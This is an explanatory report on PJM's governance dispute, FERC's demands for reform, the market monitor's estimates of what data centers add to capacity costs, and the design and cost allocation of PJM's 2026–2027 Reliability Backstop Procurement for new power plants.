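The dispute over PJM's governance is partly about two sections of the Federal Power Act. Under Section 205, PJM files a proposed rule, which it must show is just and reasonable. FERC must generally accept a proposal that meets this test, even if the commissioners would prefer another. Anyone can bring a case under Section 206, as Shapiro did, but must first prove that the existing rule is unjust and unreasonable. FERC then chooses the replacement. The right to file under Section 205 is valuable because the holder writes the proposal that FERC reviews.

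PJM can file changes to its capacity market without its members' consent, which is how it extended the cap despite their disagreement. But it needs their approval to use Section 205 to change its operating agreement, which governs the members' committees and the election of the board, as Altenburg (2026) explains in *A “Grave Legitimacy Crisis” at PJM*. Without that approval, the board can proceed only under Section 206, which is harder. A reform that reduces the members' power therefore usually needs their votes.

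The voting rules make that difficult. Each of the five member groups gets a score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of its votes in favor, and a proposal needs a total above 3.335. If all generation owners and transmission owners vote no, the proposal fails, because the other three groups can total at most 3.0. Customers can't block a proposal alone, because the other four groups can total 4.0. The customer group also includes large industrial companies, whose interests can differ from those of households.

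RTOGov (2026), a group of researchers who study grid operators, argued in comments to FERC that PJM's founders designed its governance for a mainly technical organization. PJM now runs large markets, and its rules affect what kinds of plants get built and what customers pay. In June 2026 the PJM Governors' Collaborative (2026) complained to PJM's chief executive that PJM was assigning difficult problems to the states while resisting the formal role states have in other regional grid organizations. The Organization of PJM States (2026), which represents state utility commissions, asked FERC to put it on an equal footing with PJM and the transmission owners.

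Lawyers disagree over whether states can have filing rights. In *States cannot be granted filing rights under Section 205* (Kelliher, 2026), Joseph Kelliher, a former chairman of FERC, argued that they can't. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School took a broader view of FERC's powers, arguing in *FERC has options for modernizing PJM’s governance* (Peskoe, 2026) that the commission can change how PJM divides filing rights and nominates its board. Kent Chandler, a former Kentucky regulator now at the R Street Institute, suggested a compromise in which the states' organization could submit an alternative alongside PJM's proposal, Utility Dive reported. Chandler thought this would give states real responsibility for the outcome. It would also give FERC two plans to consider when PJM needs quick decisions.

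### FERC's September deadline

FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said the July 2026 auction results added to existing "alarm bells," according to *PJM capacity auction results compound ‘alarm bells’* (Howland, 2026). At a conference on July 23, Swett said that PJM faced a "grave legitimacy crisis" and gave its members until the end of September to agree, at least in principle, on credible reforms, or FERC would use its full legal authority to impose them. Another commissioner, David LaCerte, wanted to send every member a ballot so that the public could see where each one stood, according to *FERC warns PJM’s power market players against inaction* (Tamborrino, Camacho and Aton, 2026). A White House official said at the same conference that change was coming to PJM "one way or the other."

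FERC opened a confidential mediation in August and asked PJM to prepare a first set of proposals. PJM offered eight, including these, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Outlines Governance Reforms* (2026):

- Members' votes would become advisory.
- PJM would gain the right to file changes to its energy markets and transmission planning under Section 205.
- Board members would serve nine years instead of three.
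- State representatives would join the committee that nominates the board.
- The states' organization could use Section 205 for some questions about the supply of capacity, subject to conditions that include a vote by PJM's members.

The package would have helped PJM's board most, by freeing it from the members' veto and from frequent elections. The states would have gained a new filing right, but it would still have depended partly on the members. Longer terms and advisory votes could speed up decisions, but they would leave customers with fewer ways to challenge the board over bad ones.

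In September the members considered three packages, one each from PJM, the consumer advocates and a group of members, and approved only the one from the group of members. PJM reported the result to FERC on the day it was due and said the states were not satisfied with it. State officials objected that the members had given themselves new filing rights over the supply of capacity, control over the states' say on that subject, and their own steering committee. Danielle Friel Otten, a Pennsylvania state representative, said that members had responded to a demand for a more independent PJM by voting themselves a veto.

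Swett had asked for an agreement by the end of September, and the members could say they had reached one. FERC now has to decide whether a plan that the states reject counts as credible reform. On November 2, Clara Summers of Consumers for a Better Grid, in *Federal Energy Regulators Must Stand by Promises to Reform PJM* (2026), was still urging the commission to reject the members' plan and require a formal role for states. FERC issued show-cause orders, which required PJM and other grid operators to justify or change their rules, but these concerned how large customers connect to the grid. PJM responded in November by proposing to study new power plants and large loads together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

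To carry out Swett's threat, FERC would have to show under Section 206 that PJM's present governance is unjust and unreasonable. The members' vote may have given FERC some of the evidence it needs. PJM's members also discussed filing rights in a review from 2009 to 2011 but never reached an agreement.

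## The market monitor's estimate of what data centers add to capacity costs

The capacity PJM bought in July 2026 costs $16.4 billion, even with the price cap. Monitoring Analytics, the market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of that (38%) to data centers. Across the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion (46%) to them, Utility Dive reported. These estimates reasonably measure how much less buyers would have paid if PJM had run the same auctions without data centers. They are less useful for explaining why capacity became so expensive, because the monitor's numbers imply that costs would have risen steeply anyway.

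### How the monitor gets its figure

The monitor takes data center demand out of PJM's peak forecast, which lowers the amount of capacity PJM needs. It then clears the auction again with the same offers from sellers and compares the totals:

*cost attributed to data centers = actual charges − charges without data center demand*

The 2028/2029 forecast included 21,470 megawatts of data center demand, according to Monitoring Analytics' July *Market Monitor Report* (2026). At the forecast pool requirement of 0.9401, that demand accounts for about 20,200 accredited megawatts of the reliability requirement. Without it, PJM would have needed roughly 135,800 megawatts, and the 149,182 it secured would have exceeded that by about 13,400 instead of falling short. The monitor calculates that total charges would then have fallen to about $10.1 billion, because a surplus lowers the price of all the capacity.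 Spread over the capacity PJM actually bought, that is about $200 per megawatt-day instead of $325.

| Delivery year | Existing data center demand (MW) | Forecast data center growth (MW) | Actual charges ($ billion) | Charges without data centers ($ billion) | Attributed to data centers ($ billion) | Share of actual charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | 3,273 | 4,654 | 14.7 | 5.4 | 9.3 | 63.5% |
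| 2026/2027 | 4,101 | 7,892 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 45.1% |
| 2027/2028 | 4,053 | 13,018 | 16.4 | 9.9 | 6.5 | 39.6% |
| 2028/2029 | 5,034 | 16,436 | 16.4 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 38.2% |
| All four | | | 63.6 | 34.3 | 29.4 | 46.2% |

The monitor reports some of these results as increases and others as shares, which makes them easy to misread. For 2026/2027, Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) gives an increase of 82.1%. Charges were $16.12 billion with data centers and would have been $8.85 billion without them. The difference of $7.27 billion is an 82% increase over the lower figure and a 45% share of the higher one. The 38% for 2028/2029 is a share, so it is comparable to the 45%. Comparing it with the 82% would make the effect seem to have fallen by more than half.

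### Existing data centers and forecast ones

The monitor attributed $6.5 billion in the December 2025 auction to data centers, and about $6.2 billion of that was for unbuilt data centers, Utility Dive reported. The monitor's category is slightly wider because it also includes expected growth at existing sites. Buyers owe this money whether or not the data centers open on time.

Existing data centers made up almost a quarter of the data center demand in that forecast but less than 5% of the cost, although a megawatt of existing demand needs as much capacity as a megawatt of new demand. The difference comes from the shortage. Removing only the existing sites would have lowered the requirement by about 3,750 accredited megawatts, less than PJM's shortage of 6,517, so the price would probably have stayed at the cap. Removing the forecast growth turns the shortage into a surplus, and nearly all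 of the savings come from that step. The split is therefore useful for deciding how to treat new data centers, but it would be a poor way to divide the bill between old and new ones.

The distinction also explains why two totals circulate for the three auctions through December 2025. The monitor attributed $23.1 billion to all data centers and $21.3 billion to their forecast growth alone. The headline of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) put the cost of unbuilt data centers at $47 billion, but that is roughly the cost of all capacity in the three auctions.

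No comparable split is available for the $6.3 billion from July 2026. Bowring said that month that a full analysis of the auction would follow in a few weeks. The monitor repeated the $29.4 billion total in its half-year report in August, according to Utility Dive. As of early December, it does not appear to have published a separate report on the July auction.

### How well the method holds up

The monitor assumes that sellers would have made the same offers if PJM had expected much less demand. This is plausible for a single auction, since most owners of existing plants have to offer their capacity and PJM limited the prices they could ask in July. It is much less plausible over several years. With a surplus of 13,400 megawatts, some owners would have closed old plants, and others might not have converted coal units to gas. Supply would have shrunk and the price would have partly recovered,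 so the monitor's method overstates the savings more over longer periods.

The price cap, by contrast, lowers the estimate. Forecast data center demand nearly tripled over the four auctions, while the cost the monitor attributed to it fell by a third. According to Utility Dive, the monitor expected in autumn 2025 that this cost would rise sharply in the 2028/2029 auction because the cap was due to expire. FERC extended the cap, and the cost fell slightly instead.

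By a rough calculation, data centers would have added $19.6 billion to the cost of the July 2026 auction if there had been no price cap, about three times the monitor's figure. That is PJM's estimate of the auction's cost without the cap, $29.7 billion, minus the $10.1 billion that capacity would have cost without data centers. The same calculation for December 2025, using the monitor's uncapped estimate of $26.3 billion, gives $16.4 billion instead of $6.5 billion. Both results assume that the cap and floor would not have affected an auction without data centers.

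The calculation would give about the same answer for any 21,470 megawatts of peak demand. Removing that much air conditioning would also have ended the shortage, as would bringing back enough of the coal plants that closed in the last decade. To single out data centers, the monitor must also argue that they are what changed. It does so in its reports, calling it "misleading" to attribute the results to supply and demand when ordinary growth did not cause them.

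PJM's forecasts support the monitor on this point. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 auctions, forecast data center demand grew by about 4,400 megawatts, while the forecast total peak grew by 1,375 megawatts. The forecast for all other demand therefore fell by about 3,000 megawatts, partly because PJM expected a weaker economy and fewer electric vehicles.

But data centers are only part of the reason capacity costs have risen, as Monitoring Analytics acknowledges in its August *Market Monitor Report* (2026). The auction for 2024/2025 cost $2.2 billion. The monitor calculates that without data centers, the next one would have cost $5.4 billion and the July 2026 auction $10.1 billion. Plant closures, the new ratings and Dominion's return to the auction probably explain much of that increase.

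### Replies from PJM, analysts and data center companies

In its report on the December 2025 auction, PJM also named data centers as the main cause of the shortage, but it partly blamed "global supply chain friction." The monitor argues that if developers can't build plants in time, PJM should not let utilities connect data centers that the region cannot reliably serve. In November 2025, it filed a complaint asking FERC to impose such a limit, according to *Why Blocking New Data Centers May Not Fix PJM's Price Crisis* (Allsup, 2025).

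Allsup describes a debate over whether data centers are uniquely responsible or only sped up a shift the region had long expected. The monitor has partly conceded the second view. According to the American Public Power Association, the monitor wrote in its first data center analysis, published in June 2025, that the "slower underlying dynamic" of ordinary demand growth would still play out without new data centers. But slower growth would have given developers more years to respond to rising prices.

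Boswall and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, the research firm that rebuilt PJM's reserve model, argued that the region's power bills rose by about 20% mainly because of the design of PJM's auction and the way PJM models supply and demand. The monitor shares some of these criticisms. It objects to PJM's rating method and to changes in the demand curve, and it judged the results of the three auctions through December 2025 to be uncompetitive. It differs from SemiAnalysis mainly in assigning more of the cost to data centers.

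The two explanations overlap. Data centers would have raised the price by less if PJM had counted more capacity at existing plants, and the strict ratings of those plants would have added less to costs if there had been fewer data centers. The monitor's data center analysis was the seventh set of what-if tests it ran on the July 2024 auction, and adding the results of such tests together could count the same dollars more than once. PJM (2024) responded to the first set, eight months before the monitor released its data center results.

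Data centers may also hold back supply, which the monitor's method can't measure because it keeps sellers' offers fixed. New Jersey's utility regulator found that investors are wary of new power plants partly because they don't know how many data centers will be built. Lahvis and colleagues also attributed this wariness to the prospect of further changes to PJM's market, which data centers didn't cause.

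Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House on March 4, 2026, to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers' need for energy and infrastructure. The pledge commits them to the monitor's principle but not to its estimates. Bowring told Utility Dive that they cannot keep the pledge under PJM's current rules. A company can pay its own capacity charges in full and still raise the price for everyone else, because all buyers in a zone pay the same auction price.

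### What customers actually pay

PJM told Power Magazine that the $16.4 billion is not the total cost to customers, for two reasons. First, it leaves out the 10,864 accredited megawatts from utilities that supply themselves, which would add $1.3 billion at $325 per megawatt-day. Second, it counts some capacity at the auction price although buyers pay a different price. For example, a supplier with a contract to buy capacity at $150 would still pay $150 if the plant cleared the auction at $325.

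Data centers also pay part of the cost attributed to them. The monitor's $23 billion total for the first three auctions is the increase in all customers' charges, including those of data centers, although its June 2026 plan for a separate auction described it as a cost imposed on existing customers. Data centers make up about 13% of the forecast peak for 2028/2029. If they paid that share of the $16.4 billion, other customers would pay about $14.3 billion, roughly $4 billion more than the whole auction would have cost without data centers. Other customers would pay more if some of the data centers failed to open, since those would pay nothing.

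From January through July 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $116.53 per megawatt-hour, up from $79.57 a year earlier, and capacity made up 16.6% of the total. Monitoring Analytics calculated that power would have cost $106.05, or 9% less, without data centers' effect on capacity prices. Energy costs rose by more than twice as many dollars per megawatt-hour as capacity costs, partly because of a severe January winter storm.

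The 9% excludes any effect of data centers on energy or transmission costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, put the cost of data center transmission projects approved in 2024 at $4.4 billion.

### A separate auction for data centers

Monitoring Analytics, the market monitor, wants PJM to take new data centers out of the regular auctions. Under its *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026), those auctions would cover ordinary demand and the data centers already running on June 1, 2026. The owner of a data center opened after that date would need a 15-year contract with a new power plant large enough to cover the data center's demand plus a reserve. The owner could either find a plant independently or buy the capacity in a separate auction. Projects that found their own plant could connect to the grid faster. A data center that did neither would lose power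 before other customers in a shortage, without compensation.

PJM would not need a forecast for the separate auction because each data center of 5 megawatts or more would state how much capacity it wanted to buy. A developer who had applied to three utilities for one project would have a strong reason to bid for only one site, since a winning bid would mean 15 years of payments.

Only new power plants could sell in this auction, and each would have to be in the same part of the grid as its customer. A plant's output would also have to match the data center's use hour by hour, so solar panels would qualify only with batteries or another source beside them. The monitor would exclude upgrades to existing plants, recently retired units and demand response, to stop owners from relabeling old capacity as new.

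After the auction, PJM would match plants with data centers, and the plant owners and data centers would sign contracts directly with each other. Both would then take part in PJM's regular auctions and settle any difference between the auction price and the contract price. If they had agreed on $600 per megawatt-day for capacity and the auction price was $325, the data center would pay the plant owner the other $275.

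Under the monitor's plan, the contracts would also make the two companies bear the loss if a data center never opens or a plant fails. The monitor objects to plans that make PJM or a utility the buyer because other customers would have to cover a default, and it argues that those customers should not be "a free source of insurance for data centers."

This would protect other customers well, but it could require the region to build far more than the 6,831 megawatts it lacks. Removing the 16,436 megawatts of forecast growth would lower the July 2026 requirement by about 15,500 accredited megawatts. Data center owners would then pay for 15,500 megawatts of new plants, while the regular auction would have a surplus of about 8,600 megawatts that new data centers could not use to meet their obligation. Some of the growth had probably come online by June 2026, which would make both the new construction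 and the surplus smaller. Plant owners might also retire part of the surplus, but until they did, data centers would be paying to make capacity cheaper for everyone else.

Data centers also open faster than developers can build gas plants, so many would have to wait or accept interruptions, which PJM's operators can't yet impose on a single customer. Excluding upgrades to existing plants and demand response would rule out some of the quickest ways to add supply. Upgrades provided 40% of the new capacity in the July auction, and a megawatt from an upgraded plant is as useful in a shortage as one from a new plant.

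The plan could also face a legal challenge for treating similar customers differently. A large factory opening in 2028 could buy from the regular auction, while a data center of the same size next door could not. The monitor justifies this by saying that data centers are arriving in unprecedented numbers and that their demand is unusually hard to forecast. The plan would place the legal duty on the utilities and retail suppliers that serve data centers, to avoid a conflict with state authority over retail customers. Those companies would have to show PJM that each data center had a qualifying contract.

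## The emergency purchase of new power supplies

PJM plans a one-time purchase of new capacity, called the Reliability Backstop Procurement, to fill the gap left by the July 2026 auction. Contracts would last up to 15 years. Unlike the regular auction, the backstop would pay only for new supply, and each seller would get the price it asked for. PJM filed the plan with FERC on July 31, 2026, and hoped to start taking offers on September 30. FERC suspended the plan on September 29, largely over who should pay, and PJM now aims to start on March 1, 2027.

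### From the White House to FERC

On January 16, 2026, the White House's National Energy Dominance Council and the governors of all 13 PJM states published a Statement of Principles that asked PJM to hold an emergency auction. According to the American Public Power Association, they wanted more than $15 billion of new baseload plants, which can run around the clock. The plants' owners would be assured of revenue for 15 years.

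The principles also set out who would pay, according to Mondaq's *White House and Governors Call for PJM Emergency Procurement Auction*. Load-serving entities would pay first if they served new data centers that had neither secured their own capacity nor agreed to be cut off in a shortage. Any remaining costs would go to load-serving entities still short of capacity, in proportion to their shortfalls. State regulators would then use their authority over retail rates to pass the costs on to data centers.

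PJM had no representative at the White House event. Hours later its board announced its own decision to start a backstop purchase, Utility Dive reported. PJM's existing rules would have required it to wait until three auctions in a row had fallen short. PJM had already bought nearly all the supply offered in December 2025, according to its *Problem/Opportunity Statement* (2026), so another regular auction was unlikely to help much. The board called the purchase a "transitional measure." Analysts at Jefferies expected it "to snowball into more," and estimated that the shortfalls for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 could support over 12.5 gigawatts of new combined-cycle gas plants.

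PJM published a first design in April and planned to hold the auction in March 2027. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said the plan "does not fit" what the White House and the governors wanted, according to E&E News' *FERC presses on with closely watched data center rulemaking*. Energy Central's *PJM accelerates backstop auction amid uncertainty over data center cost allocation* reported that she was also "perplexed" by the distant date. On May 19, PJM's board moved the auction to September 2026. Its chair, Paula Conboy, wrote that waiting until 2027 would create a "heightened reliability risk," according to Acharya's *PJM moves up ‘backstop’ reliability auction to September* (2026).

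That left about ten weeks to finish the design. PJM's members had voted on the competing proposals by early July (Howland, 2026, *PJM stakeholders advance data center backstop procurement plan*). The board chose its version on July 27, and PJM filed it with FERC four days later in docket ER26-3380.

### Who can sell and how PJM would choose

PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) sets out the July design. To compete, a power plant must:

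- add capacity that the grid does not have now, using new connection rights or those of a plant that had closed or announced its closure by April 10, 2026
- have no commitment from a capacity auction that PJM has already held
- start operating by June 1, 2032

New demand response can compete too, which the market monitor's rival plan would not allow. But the companies that sign up flexible customers must identify each site and show contracts for the full 15 years. Few factory owners are likely to promise how they will use electricity in 2043, so this condition may keep out some of the supply that could be ready soonest.

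All contracts end in May 2043. A plant that opens in June 2028 would get 15 years of payments, and one that opens at the June 2032 deadline would get 11. The seller names a price per megawatt-day of accredited capacity and receives that price if PJM selects the project.

PJM would first check that each project meets its entry requirements. It would then rank the projects by the delivery year in which they can start, using cost only to rank projects that start in the same year. A $700 offer from a plant opening in June 2029 would rank ahead of a $400 offer from one opening a year later. This makes sense if the shortage is urgent, but it could let developers with early projects charge more.

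The main protection against high prices is a limit of $555 per megawatt-day on the average cost of the selected offers, weighted by their size. Individual offers can exceed the limit, so PJM could accept 1,000 megawatts at $700 if it also accepted 1,000 megawatts at $410, because the two average $555. PJM took the figure from the highest price on its demand curve for 2028/2029, and the July auction would have cleared at almost exactly that price without its price cap.

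The plant must also offer its capacity in PJM's regular auctions at a price of zero, which all but guarantees that it sells there. The backstop contract then makes up the difference:

*backstop payment = contract price − price earned in the regular auctions*

If the contract price were $500 per megawatt-day and the auction price were $325, the owner would receive another $175. If the auction price rose to $600, the owner would pay back $100. The payment covers capacity only, so the owner keeps any profit from selling energy.

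Owners bear the risk that PJM lowers their plants' ratings. If the owner of a 100-megawatt gas turbine commits 67 accredited megawatts and PJM later cuts the turbine's rating to 59%, as it has for 2029/2030, the owner would be paid for 59 megawatts. Developers must also include the cost of any grid upgrades in their offers.

A plant that opens late owes 20% of its contract price for each missing megawatt, unless grid upgrades are the only cause of the delay. For 500 megawatts at $500 per megawatt per day, the charge is about $18 million a year. The developer must post three years of it, about $55 million, with the offer. PJM cancels the contract if the plant is still not ready after three years. The charge makes delivery more likely, but a developer whose costs have risen sharply might still decide to lose the $55 million rather than build the plant.

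### Private contracts and the voluntary plan the board rejected

PJM is also trying to match data center companies with power plant developers so they can sign contracts directly with each other. Its consultants, Charles River Associates, asked for proposals on June 9, with a deadline of July 21. PJM expected the first matches in August and several more rounds over six to nine months.

Each megawatt covered by these contracts reduces PJM's target by one megawatt. Without this adjustment, customers would pay for new supply to serve a data center that already had its own. A developer who can't find a buyer can bid in the central purchase, but can't leave it afterward for a better private deal. Projects that PJM turns down can go back to the matching process.

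A coalition of PJM's members wanted to make the central purchase voluntary as well. Under their plan, companies would have subscribed for as much new capacity as they wanted. The plan won more than two-thirds of the weighted vote, so at least some generation or transmission owners must have supported it.

Conboy (2026), in *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path*, explained that the board rejected the plan because it might not have produced enough capacity to close the gap. This concern is reasonable because everyone on the grid benefits when a new plant makes shortages less likely, so each company has a reason to let others pay for it. But voluntary subscriptions would have largely avoided the dispute over costs, because only subscribers would have paid. They would also have tested the demand forecast, since a developer with a speculative project is unlikely to sign up for 15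 years of payments.

In October, FERC rejected most of a companion plan to cut power first to new large loads that lack matching supply (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Data center companies therefore now have less reason to sign private contracts than the board intended.

### FERC's order of September 29

PJM has written that FERC "largely accepted" the backstop plan, while the news article *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026) described the plan as "only partially approved." Both descriptions fit parts of the order.

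FERC accepted the filing but suspended it for five months, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* (2026) explains. It also opened a paper hearing, a case that it decides from written arguments, on three parts of the plan:

- how PJM would divide the costs
- what a transmission owner would owe if it left PJM
- how much collateral load-serving entities would have to post

Acceptance with a suspension is weaker than final approval. It lets a rule take effect when the suspension ends, while FERC is still deciding whether the disputed parts are just and reasonable. FERC also opened a Section 206 case, which would let it order changes after the hearing. It encouraged PJM to avoid the hearing by filing a new proposal that addressed FERC's concerns.

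FERC did not send the 15-year contracts, the ranking of offers or the $555 limit to the hearing, so PJM is right that most of the design survived. But the three disputed parts that FERC did send all affect who pays or who covers unpaid charges. PJM could hardly have asked companies to take on charges until 2043 before settling those questions, and it postponed the purchase immediately.

The suspension returned the start date to March 2027, which Swett had criticized in the spring as too late. One advantage for customers is that PJM's next demand forecast is due in January 2027, so the target can now take account of utilities' lower data center forecasts. Under the July timetable, PJM would have signed contracts for up to 6,831 megawatts by early December, based on the old forecast.

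In October the US Energy Department filed a statement supporting FERC's recommendations and urged PJM to comply promptly, according to the department's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026). The department wants large customers to "build, bring, or buy" the capacity they need, so that households and other businesses do not subsidize them.

### How the first and amended plans divide the cost

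PJM filed its amended plan on October 29. The table compares it with the July version, using PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) for the changes.

| | July 31 filing | October 29 filing |
|---|---|---|
| Period for offers | September 30 to October 21, 2026 | March 1 to March 28, 2027 |
| Results | By December 2, 2026 | May 10, 2027 |
| Basis for each area's share of the cost | Growth between the forecast peaks for summer 2026 and summer 2028 | Firm large-load growth between the actual 2026 summer peak and the 2028/2029 forecast |
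| Collateral from load-serving entities | $1.5 million per megawatt | A lower uniform rate, with revised payment terms |
| Departure from PJM | A transmission owner settles the remaining charges before it leaves | A load-serving entity stays responsible for its charges until the contracts end |
| Opt-out for some city utilities and cooperatives | Yes, with conditions | No |
| Opt-out for areas with programs to cut peak demand | Yes, if state law establishes the program | Yes, with a plan of at least five years |

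Both versions divide the cost in two steps, first among areas of the grid and then among the load-serving entities in each area. Utilities that supply their own capacity outside the auctions pay nothing.

In the July version, an area's share depended on its projected demand growth between the summers of 2026 and 2028 in PJM's January 2026 forecast. PJM would have fixed that share for the full 15 years, so an area would have kept paying the same share even if developers canceled data centers counted in the forecast.

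The amended version starts from the demand PJM recorded in summer 2026. Utilities must report their firm large-load growth before the March offer period, and PJM divides the cost according to those reports. Suppose the January 2026 forecast showed 500 megawatts of growth in each of two areas. Under the July method, each area would pay half. If the first area's utility reports only 100 megawatts of firm large-load growth and the second's reports 500, the amended method would charge the first area about 17% of the cost and the second 83%.

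This ties the cost more closely to the customers who cause it. It also gives utilities a reason to underreport, because every megawatt they leave out moves some of the cost to other areas. PJM will have some means of checking, because the October order that rejected most of the companion plan also accepted PJM's definition of a large load and a registry in which utilities must list large loads.

### What the states have to do

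PJM bills load-serving entities, and the states decide how the cost is passed on to data centers and other retail customers. In her July letter, Conboy wrote that the federal government, the states and large customers had all stressed that new large loads should pay the costs they cause. "State action will be essential," she added. PJM's filing four days later also made the plan's success depend on the states, Howland reported.

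Under the July design, a state regulator would decide which customers should pay. City councils and cooperative boards would make that decision where they set the rates. The local utility would then assign each chosen customer a number of backstop megawatts and report it to PJM, much as it already reports customers' shares of peak demand. PJM would bill the companies that supply those customers.

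If no one gave such instructions, PJM would spread the cost over all customers in the area. For example, an area might have a peak demand of 20,000 megawatts, including 1,000 from new data centers, and owe $84 million a year for the backstop. If PJM divided the cost in proportion to peak demand, the data centers would pay about $4 million and everyone else about $80 million. Existing customers would pay 95% of the cost of capacity that PJM bought because of the data centers.

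State consumer advocates doubted that the states could fix this afterward. In comments on an earlier version of the plan, the Joint Consumer Advocates pointed out that PJM could charge a supplier that served no data centers, for example because the expected ones never opened. A regulator could not pass that charge on to a data center, because the supplier would not serve any. The advocates argued that PJM was ignoring the January principles, which assign the cost first to companies with data centers that lack their own supply.

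The amended method reduces this problem by counting only firm large loads, but a firm project can still fail. If it does, the contracts with the new plants continue, and other customers in the area risk having to pay for them. States could shift this risk to data center companies by requiring them to pay a minimum amount for many years, whether or not they use the power, and to provide collateral in case they leave.

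Public utilities had a different worry, since many answer to a city or a cooperative's members instead of a state commission. In PJM's *Stakeholder feedback on reliability backstop procurement* (2026), the Blue Ridge Power Agency, a public power group in Virginia, supported adding supply quickly as long as PJM protected customers from higher capacity prices. The board later let utilities outside state regulation opt out if they showed they could not assign the cost to large loads and had written support from the governor, the body that sets their rates and the data center company. PJM removed the opt-out in October, so those utilities will have to write their own rules.

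### Collateral and the cost of leaving PJM

Load-serving entities would owe backstop charges for up to 15 years, and some could go out of business during that time. If one failed to pay, PJM would divide the unpaid charges among the others. To limit that risk, the July filing required each entity to post $1.5 million per megawatt of its obligation.

At the $555 limit and an auction price of $325, a load-serving entity would pay about $84,000 a year per megawatt, or $1.26 million over 15 years. Unless auction prices fell, the collateral was larger than all the charges it was meant to secure. It came to more than $10 billion for 6,831 megawatts. A developer who offered a plant at $555 would have posted only about $122,000 per megawatt, a twelfth of what a load-serving entity would have posted.

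PJM's amended plan has a lower rate and more flexible terms. The consulting firm ICF concluded that the changes reduce the risk for utilities, according to Howland. The revisions also leave less money to cover a default, so the companies that keep paying take on more of the risk.

The exit rules matter because several governors have threatened to pull their states out of PJM. Under the July version, a transmission owner with a share of the backstop had to pay all its remaining charges, or post collateral for them, before it could leave. For a 1,000-megawatt share with ten years left, those charges could have totaled about $2 billion at the price limit. PJM argued that its remaining members should not have to cover the departing company's share, and it cited a 2008 FERC decision on a similar question.

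The October version instead makes the load-serving entity responsible, and that entity still owes the charges after it leaves PJM. A load-serving entity is the company that PJM bills for capacity, and it may not own any transmission lines. If a state left PJM, its suppliers would still have to pay for the new plants until 2043.

### What the purchase could cost

At the price limit, 6,831 megawatts would cost about $1.4 billion a year:

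*6,831 megawatts × $555 × 365 days ≈ $1.38 billion*

If the target fell to 630 megawatts, the low end of Jefferies' estimate, the gross cost would be about $130 million a year. In both cases, the plants' earnings in the regular capacity auctions would cover part of the cost. The table's figures are based on the regular price staying at $325.

| Annual amount | 6,831 MW | 630 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Gross cost at $555 | $1.38 billion | $128 million |
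| Earned in the regular auctions at $325 | $810 million | $75 million |
| Left to collect through backstop charges | $573 million | $53 million |

Customers also fund the regular auction revenue through their ordinary capacity charges. Even if every state assigned all the backstop charges to data centers, those charges would cover only about 41% of the gross cost in this example. All buyers of capacity, including data centers, would share the other 59%.

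The backstop charge rises when the auction price falls. At the current price floor of $175, the charge for 6,831 megawatts would be about $947 million a year. The floor expires after the auction for 2029/2030. A low price is most likely if the expected data centers aren't built and the region has spare capacity. The charge would therefore probably be highest when the region least needed the new plants, although the companies that owe it would also pay less for the rest of their capacity.

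Over a full 15-year term at $555, a combined-cycle plant would earn about $2.4 million per installed megawatt, or around four-fifths of a construction cost of $3 million, before interest. The owner could recover the rest from energy sales. Contracts like these could plausibly get a gas plant built, which the one-year auctions have mostly failed to do. However, a plant that opens in 2032 would earn only $1.7 million per megawatt, so the long wait for turbines makes the offer considerably less attractive to developers.

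### Whether new plants can run by June 2028

Under the October timetable, utilities report their large loads before offers open on March 1, 2027. Offers close on March 28, PJM sets the final target on April 28, and PJM publishes the results on May 10. Developers must therefore commit to a price and post collateral a month before they know whether PJM will buy 6,800 megawatts or a tenth of that. The schedule depends on FERC accepting the amended plan.

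The results would come less than 13 months before the delivery year starts on June 1, 2028. That is too late to begin a gas plant, which can take five years or more, and PJM's deadline for new plants is four years after that date. The purchase will probably do little for the summer of 2028, although batteries, demand response, and plants already under construction with unsold capacity could be ready in time.

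There may not be many such plants. About 44 gigawatts of projects had reached PJM's construction stage by autumn 2025, but only 11.3 gigawatts were being built or partly in service, according to Utility Dive. The rest were still in engineering and procurement, or on hold. By early October, 2.1 gigawatts had started operating in 2025, compared with 4.8 in all of 2024.

Most of the backstop's new supply would instead arrive between 2029 and 2032, when PJM expects to need more than in 2028. The target comes from a single year's shortage, so it could be much too small for those years if demand grows as PJM forecasts, or too big if the forecasts keep falling. After the December 2025 auction, FERC commissioner David Rosner called it "really troubling" that the region could not quickly add five or six big plants, Utility Dive reported. Filling the July gap would take about six combined-cycle plants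 of roughly 1,460 megawatts each.

PJM has also created a faster way for large plants to connect to the grid, the Expedited Interconnection Track, which FERC approved in June 2026. PJM will take up to ten requests a year for two years, from projects of at least 250 megawatts that can start operating within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). It will study them outside its normal process, which reviews projects in groups. Twenty such projects would add at least 5,000 megawatts of installed capacity.

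Clean energy companies opposed the track, and the trade group Advanced Energy United was among those that challenged it at FERC, according to the group's *Amid Unprecedented Demand Growth, PJM Readies Ambitious Response*. The minimum size rules out many solar and battery projects, which can be among the quickest to build. FERC found that the entry requirements properly limit the track to plants more likely to meet the region's needs on time, the Troutman Energy Report explained. Rosner agreed with the decision but wrote separately that it would not get anything built without help from governors, state regulators, legislatures and developers.

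Plants that win a backstop contract get no priority in connecting to the grid, because PJM decided against a special connection process for them. They must go through the standard review, which has strict paperwork rules. In August 2026, PJM removed a 750-megawatt project by Oklo, a nuclear reactor developer, from the current group over gaps in its application. Oklo argued that it had fixed the problems PJM first identified, but FERC rejected its complaint in September. A project that qualifies for the fast track and takes the full three years would open in the second half of 2029 at the earliest, more than a year into the shortage that the backstop is supposed to fill.

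## The plan to cut power to data centers during shortages

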